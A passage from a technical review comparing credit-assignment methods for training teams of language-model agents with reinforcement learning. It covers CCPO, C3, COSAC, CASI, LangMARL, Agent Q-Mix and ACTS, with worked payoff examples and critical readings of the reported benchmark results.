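The solo answer does not depend on what the Thinker wrote, so subtracting its reward leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged, as with COMA's baseline. Li, Tian and colleagues prove that this subtraction can also reduce noise, but they compare it with an update that subtracts nothing, whereas GRPO already subtracts the group's average. Suppose all four team runs get the right answer, while the Solver alone is right twice and wrong twice. GRPO with a shared reward gives all four of the Thinker's messages zero credit. CCPO gives positive credit to the two paired with wrong solo answers and negative credit to the other two, although all four worked equally well. The solo answers are separate random draws, so they carry no information about which message was better.

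CCPO's gains over the shared reward are small. With GRPO, CCPO did better on MATH500's 500 questions for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, or 5 to 11 more correct answers. On the 40 problems of AMC23, it ranged from 15 points better to 12.5 points worse. With a different optimiser, one model scored 84.4% on MATH500 with CCPO and 87.0% with the shared reward. Each result comes from a single training run.

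### Replacing a message and running the team again

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents C3, which returns to a point in the conversation, samples several alternative messages, and lets the later agents finish the job after each one. An alternative's credit is its average reward minus the average reward of the other alternatives. C3 therefore replaces COMA's full list of actions with a small sample, and COMA's critic with real outcomes. The credit is exact on average if the text log contains everything that influences the later agents. This guarantee fails if an agent changes an outside system that the log cannot restore.

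Chen, Sun and colleagues used these reruns to evaluate a learned critic. They ranked alternative messages by their average reward over 16 reruns. C3's ranking from four reruns had a correlation of 0.69 with the 16-rerun ranking, while a critic trained on the same data reached 0.29. They also proved that removing an agent shifts the credit of all its alternative messages by the same amount, which agrees with the CCPO example above.

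During training, C3 samples two plans per question and four answers to each plan. This gives eight outcomes from ten messages, whereas eight separate runs would need 16. With answers limited to 512 word pieces, teams trained with C3 averaged 82.8% on MATH500 over five runs, against 74.5% for MAGRPO and 69.3% for MAPPO. On the easier GSM8K, C3 and MAGRPO tied at 93.4%. Another test raised the limit to 2,048 word pieces and used one trained model per method. There, C3 improved on the starting model by 2.3 points on average and MAPPO by 1.2. The larger gap in the first test may therefore come partly from learning to keep answers short.

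C3's rankings are less reliable when a message hardly affects the result. Chen, Sun and colleagues split the reruns for the opening message into two halves and compared the rankings from each half. The correlation was 0.64 in a team of two and 0.01 in a chain of ten. The noise per message did not depend on team size, but the first agent's choice of words had almost no effect on the result in the long chain.

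### Credit for the effect on later agents

C3 needs a new reward for every rerun, which is costly if the reward comes from another language model or a physical robot. COSAC estimates the same kind of credit without extra rewards. For a team that acts in a fixed order, it defines agent k's credit as

A_k = E[R | a_1, …, a_k] − E[R | a_1, …, a_(k−1)]

This is the change in the team's expected reward after agent k acts, with earlier actions fixed and later agents responding according to their policies. *COSAC* presents it as an extension of the aristocrat utility to teams that take turns.

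To estimate it, the learner fits a sum of per-agent scores φ to the rewards in the batch by ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large scores. The credit then has two parts:

A_k = [φ_k(a_k) − E φ_k] + Σ over later agents j of [E(φ_j | a_1, …, a_k) − E(φ_j | a_1, …, a_(k−1))]

The first bracket compares the agent's action with its own average. The sum measures how much the action led later agents towards better or worse actions. The learner estimates the sum by sampling continuations from the later agents' policies and scoring them with φ, which requires generating additional text but no additional rewards.

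If agent 1 tosses a coin in the game with payoffs of 0, 1, 1 and 8, and agent 2 sees the result and copies it 90% of the time, playing A gives an expected reward of 0.1 and playing B gives 7.3. The best additive fit gives each agent a gap of 4 between B and A. The table compares the exact credits with the fitted ones.

| Actions | Exact credit, agent 1 | From the fit, agent 1 | Exact credit, agent 2 | From the fit, agent 2 |
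|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | −3.6 | −3.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| A, then B | −3.6 | −3.6 | +0.9 | +3.6 |
| B, then A | +3.6 | +3.6 | −6.3 | −3.6 |
| B, then B | +3.6 | +3.6 | +0.7 | +0.4 |

Agent 1's credit for playing B is 3.6, of which 2 comes from its own score and 1.6 from making agent 2 more likely to play B. Agent 2's credits have the right signs but the wrong sizes, because a sum of the agents' scores cannot represent how much more agent 2's B is worth after agent 1 plays B.

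The regression only works if actions recur, so the learner has to sort free text into groups. In one experiment, four small models answered science questions in turn, and the learner grouped their messages by the answer chosen. When the reward depended on the team agreeing on the right answer, COSAC's reward averaged 0.72 over training and ended at 0.91, while MAGRPO's averaged 0.66 and ended at 0.84. When the reward depended on each agent's own correctness, MAGRPO finished slightly ahead, at 0.92 against 0.90. The experiment used only ten questions, chosen because the agents initially disagreed on them.

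In the second experiment, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser wrote short programs. The learner grouped messages by similarity of meaning and added scores for pairs of groups. COSAC raised the average training reward from 0.867 to 0.948, but one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the gain. COSAC won four tasks, tied two and lost four. The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs, so COSAC mostly learned faster without ending up better. It also ran at four times its default learning rate to make up for its smaller credits.

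### Removing search queries in every combination

*CASI* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies Shapley credit to a language model that writes several search queries at once for advertising search on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. The model rewrites a user's request as five queries, the system merges the ads they find, and only the merged set receives a reward. Each query's credit is its Shapley value, the average gain from adding it across all possible orders of the five queries. A fixed model estimates the value of each set of queries.

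The learner runs each query once, stores the results, and uses them to score every combination of queries. Five queries require 31 scores, compared with one for a shared reward, but no new text or searches. The learner then subtracts the average credit from each query's credit, limits the size of the difference, and adds it to the shared advantage. These additions sum to zero across the five queries.

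Suppose there is room for two ads. Two of three queries find the same ad, worth 10, and the third finds another, worth 4.

| Credit rule | Each duplicate query | The different query |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the query alone | 10 | 4 |
| Loss if the query is removed | 0 | 4 |
| Shapley value (CASI) | 5 | 4 |

Removing one query at a time makes both duplicates look worthless, while scoring each query alone hides the duplication. The Shapley value falls between the two, but here it still slightly favours the duplicates. Redundancy is common in the real system. When Cheng and colleagues replayed the ad auctions for 1,171 requests, 64% of query pairs were worth less together than the sum of their separate contributions.

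In a replay of 1,000 new requests, the model scored 60.3 before reinforcement learning, 43.3 after training with the shared reward, 55.0 with credit for each query alone, and 66.7 with CASI. Each trained score is an average of five runs. CASI's gain over the shared reward is the largest among these methods, but the shared reward was an unusually weak baseline because training with it lowered the model's score. In a week-long live test, the CASI model raised the main measure of advertiser value by 3.5% over the existing system. That test did not include a model trained with a shared reward, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the credit rule.

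The credits are based on rough estimates. The fixed model's estimate of whether adding a query helped or hurt matched the auction replay only 59% of the time. When Cheng and colleagues switched to a different scoring model, Shapley credits matched the replay no better than credits from scoring each query alone.

### Credit in words

*LangMARL* keeps the central critic but makes it a language model. The critic reads a complete episode and writes a comment for each agent on how its actions helped or hurt the result. A second model turns each comment into a suggested change to that agent's instructions, and further models merge the suggestions and rewrite the instructions. The agents' weights never change. The credit is explicit because each agent gets its own assessment, but no formula defines it, so nobody can check it by calculation.

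After five rounds, LangMARL scored 60.2% on HotPotQA, a question-answering test, and 56.0% on a mathematics test. The best rival methods, which rewrite instructions without assigning each agent separate credit, scored 59.1% and 53.8%. LangMARL's lead was clearer in Pistonball, where a row of pistons moves a ball and each piston sees only its own surroundings. The lead grew from 3.7 points with ten pistons to 8.6 with twenty, as one would expect if separate credit matters more in larger teams. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separate credit.

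### Value mixing for communication

*Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies QMIX to teams of three language-model agents. In each round, an agent picks one of six ways to communicate, such as working alone, broadcasting to everyone or debating with one partner. QMIX trains these choices on a reward for accuracy minus a penalty for the amount of text. The choices determine who reads whose messages, and the frozen language models write them.

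ACTS, by Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Who Talks to Whom*, also has six modes, including one that switches an agent off. It lets agents choose partners by role and recent state, and replaces QMIX's mixing network with

Q_tot = b + Σ β_i Q_i

Each weight β_i is zero or positive and depends on the state and on which agents are currently connected to agent i. When these are fixed, the team value is a weighted sum, so ACTS cannot fit payoffs like 0, 1, 1 and 8 within a round.

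Monotonicity requires that if one mode does better than another for an agent under some choice of its teammates' modes in that round, it never does worse under any other choice. Suppose two agents hold the same useful fact and the best plan is for exactly one of them to broadcast it. Each agent should then broadcast only if the other stays silent, since a second broadcast is wasteful. As in the XOR game, a monotonic mixer cannot fit such payoffs, but the agents may still learn one of the two good plans.

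Li, Tian and colleagues argue that monotonic mixing suits language teams badly because a message's effect depends heavily on context and can be helpful or harmful. This is true of messages written at the same time. If two agents each write half of a program and must use the same data format, the better format for each depends on what the other chooses. But monotonicity restricts only actions taken in the same step. If the second agent reads the first half before writing, its utilities can favour the format it has just read. When only one agent acts per step, the mixer has no simultaneous choices to misrepresent, provided that agents can see the relevant information.

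The same objection applies if a method treats a whole conversation as one joint action and scores each message without regard to what came before. *COSAC* includes a test of this kind, where two agents act in turn and receive a reward of 1 if their action numbers are both odd or both even, and −1 otherwise. With one score per agent, COSAC learned more slowly than with a shared reward. It learned faster than the shared reward once scores for pairs of actions were added.

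A more basic obstacle with free text is that QMIX agents choose the action with the highest utility, and no agent can score every possible message. Both communication methods avoid this by giving agents six modes to choose from.

Neither paper tests whether monotonicity hurts performance. ACTS and Agent Q-Mix both use monotonic mixers, and neither paper includes an unrestricted mixer or agents that learn separately from the team reward. ACTS averaged 75.0% over nine benchmarks with one language model and 69.4% with another, against 71.8% and 63.2% for Agent Q-Mix. In the ablation, replacing ACTS's mixer with QMIX's gave exactly Agent Q-Mix's averages on both models. Those results may therefore be for Agent Q-Mix itself, which also lacks ACTS's other changes. Scores also vary between the papers for reasons unrelated to credit. The same model, prompted directly with no team, solved 20% of the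 AIME 2026 mathematics problems in Jiang and colleagues' tests and 87% in those of Li, Yu and colleagues.

### Are these teams decentralised?

CTDE originally meant that each trained agent acts only on its own observations. Both communication methods discard the mixing network after training, but their agents still share information when choosing actions. In Agent Q-Mix, a network passes features between agents along the current communication links, so an agent decides alone only if it has no links. In ACTS, each agent's choice uses the internal states of all the others, whether or not they are connected. This requires a channel between all agents, which the original definition does not assume.

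Teams trained with CCPO, C3 or COSAC fit the definition if the messages an agent receives count as observations. The restriction then makes little difference, because later agents can read what earlier ones wrote. CASI has no team at execution, since a single model writes all five queries in one output.

The piston agents in LangMARL and the agents in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* are closest to the original setting, because each agent receives a private observation and chooses from a short, fixed list of options. A critic could therefore again output a value for every option, as COMA requires.
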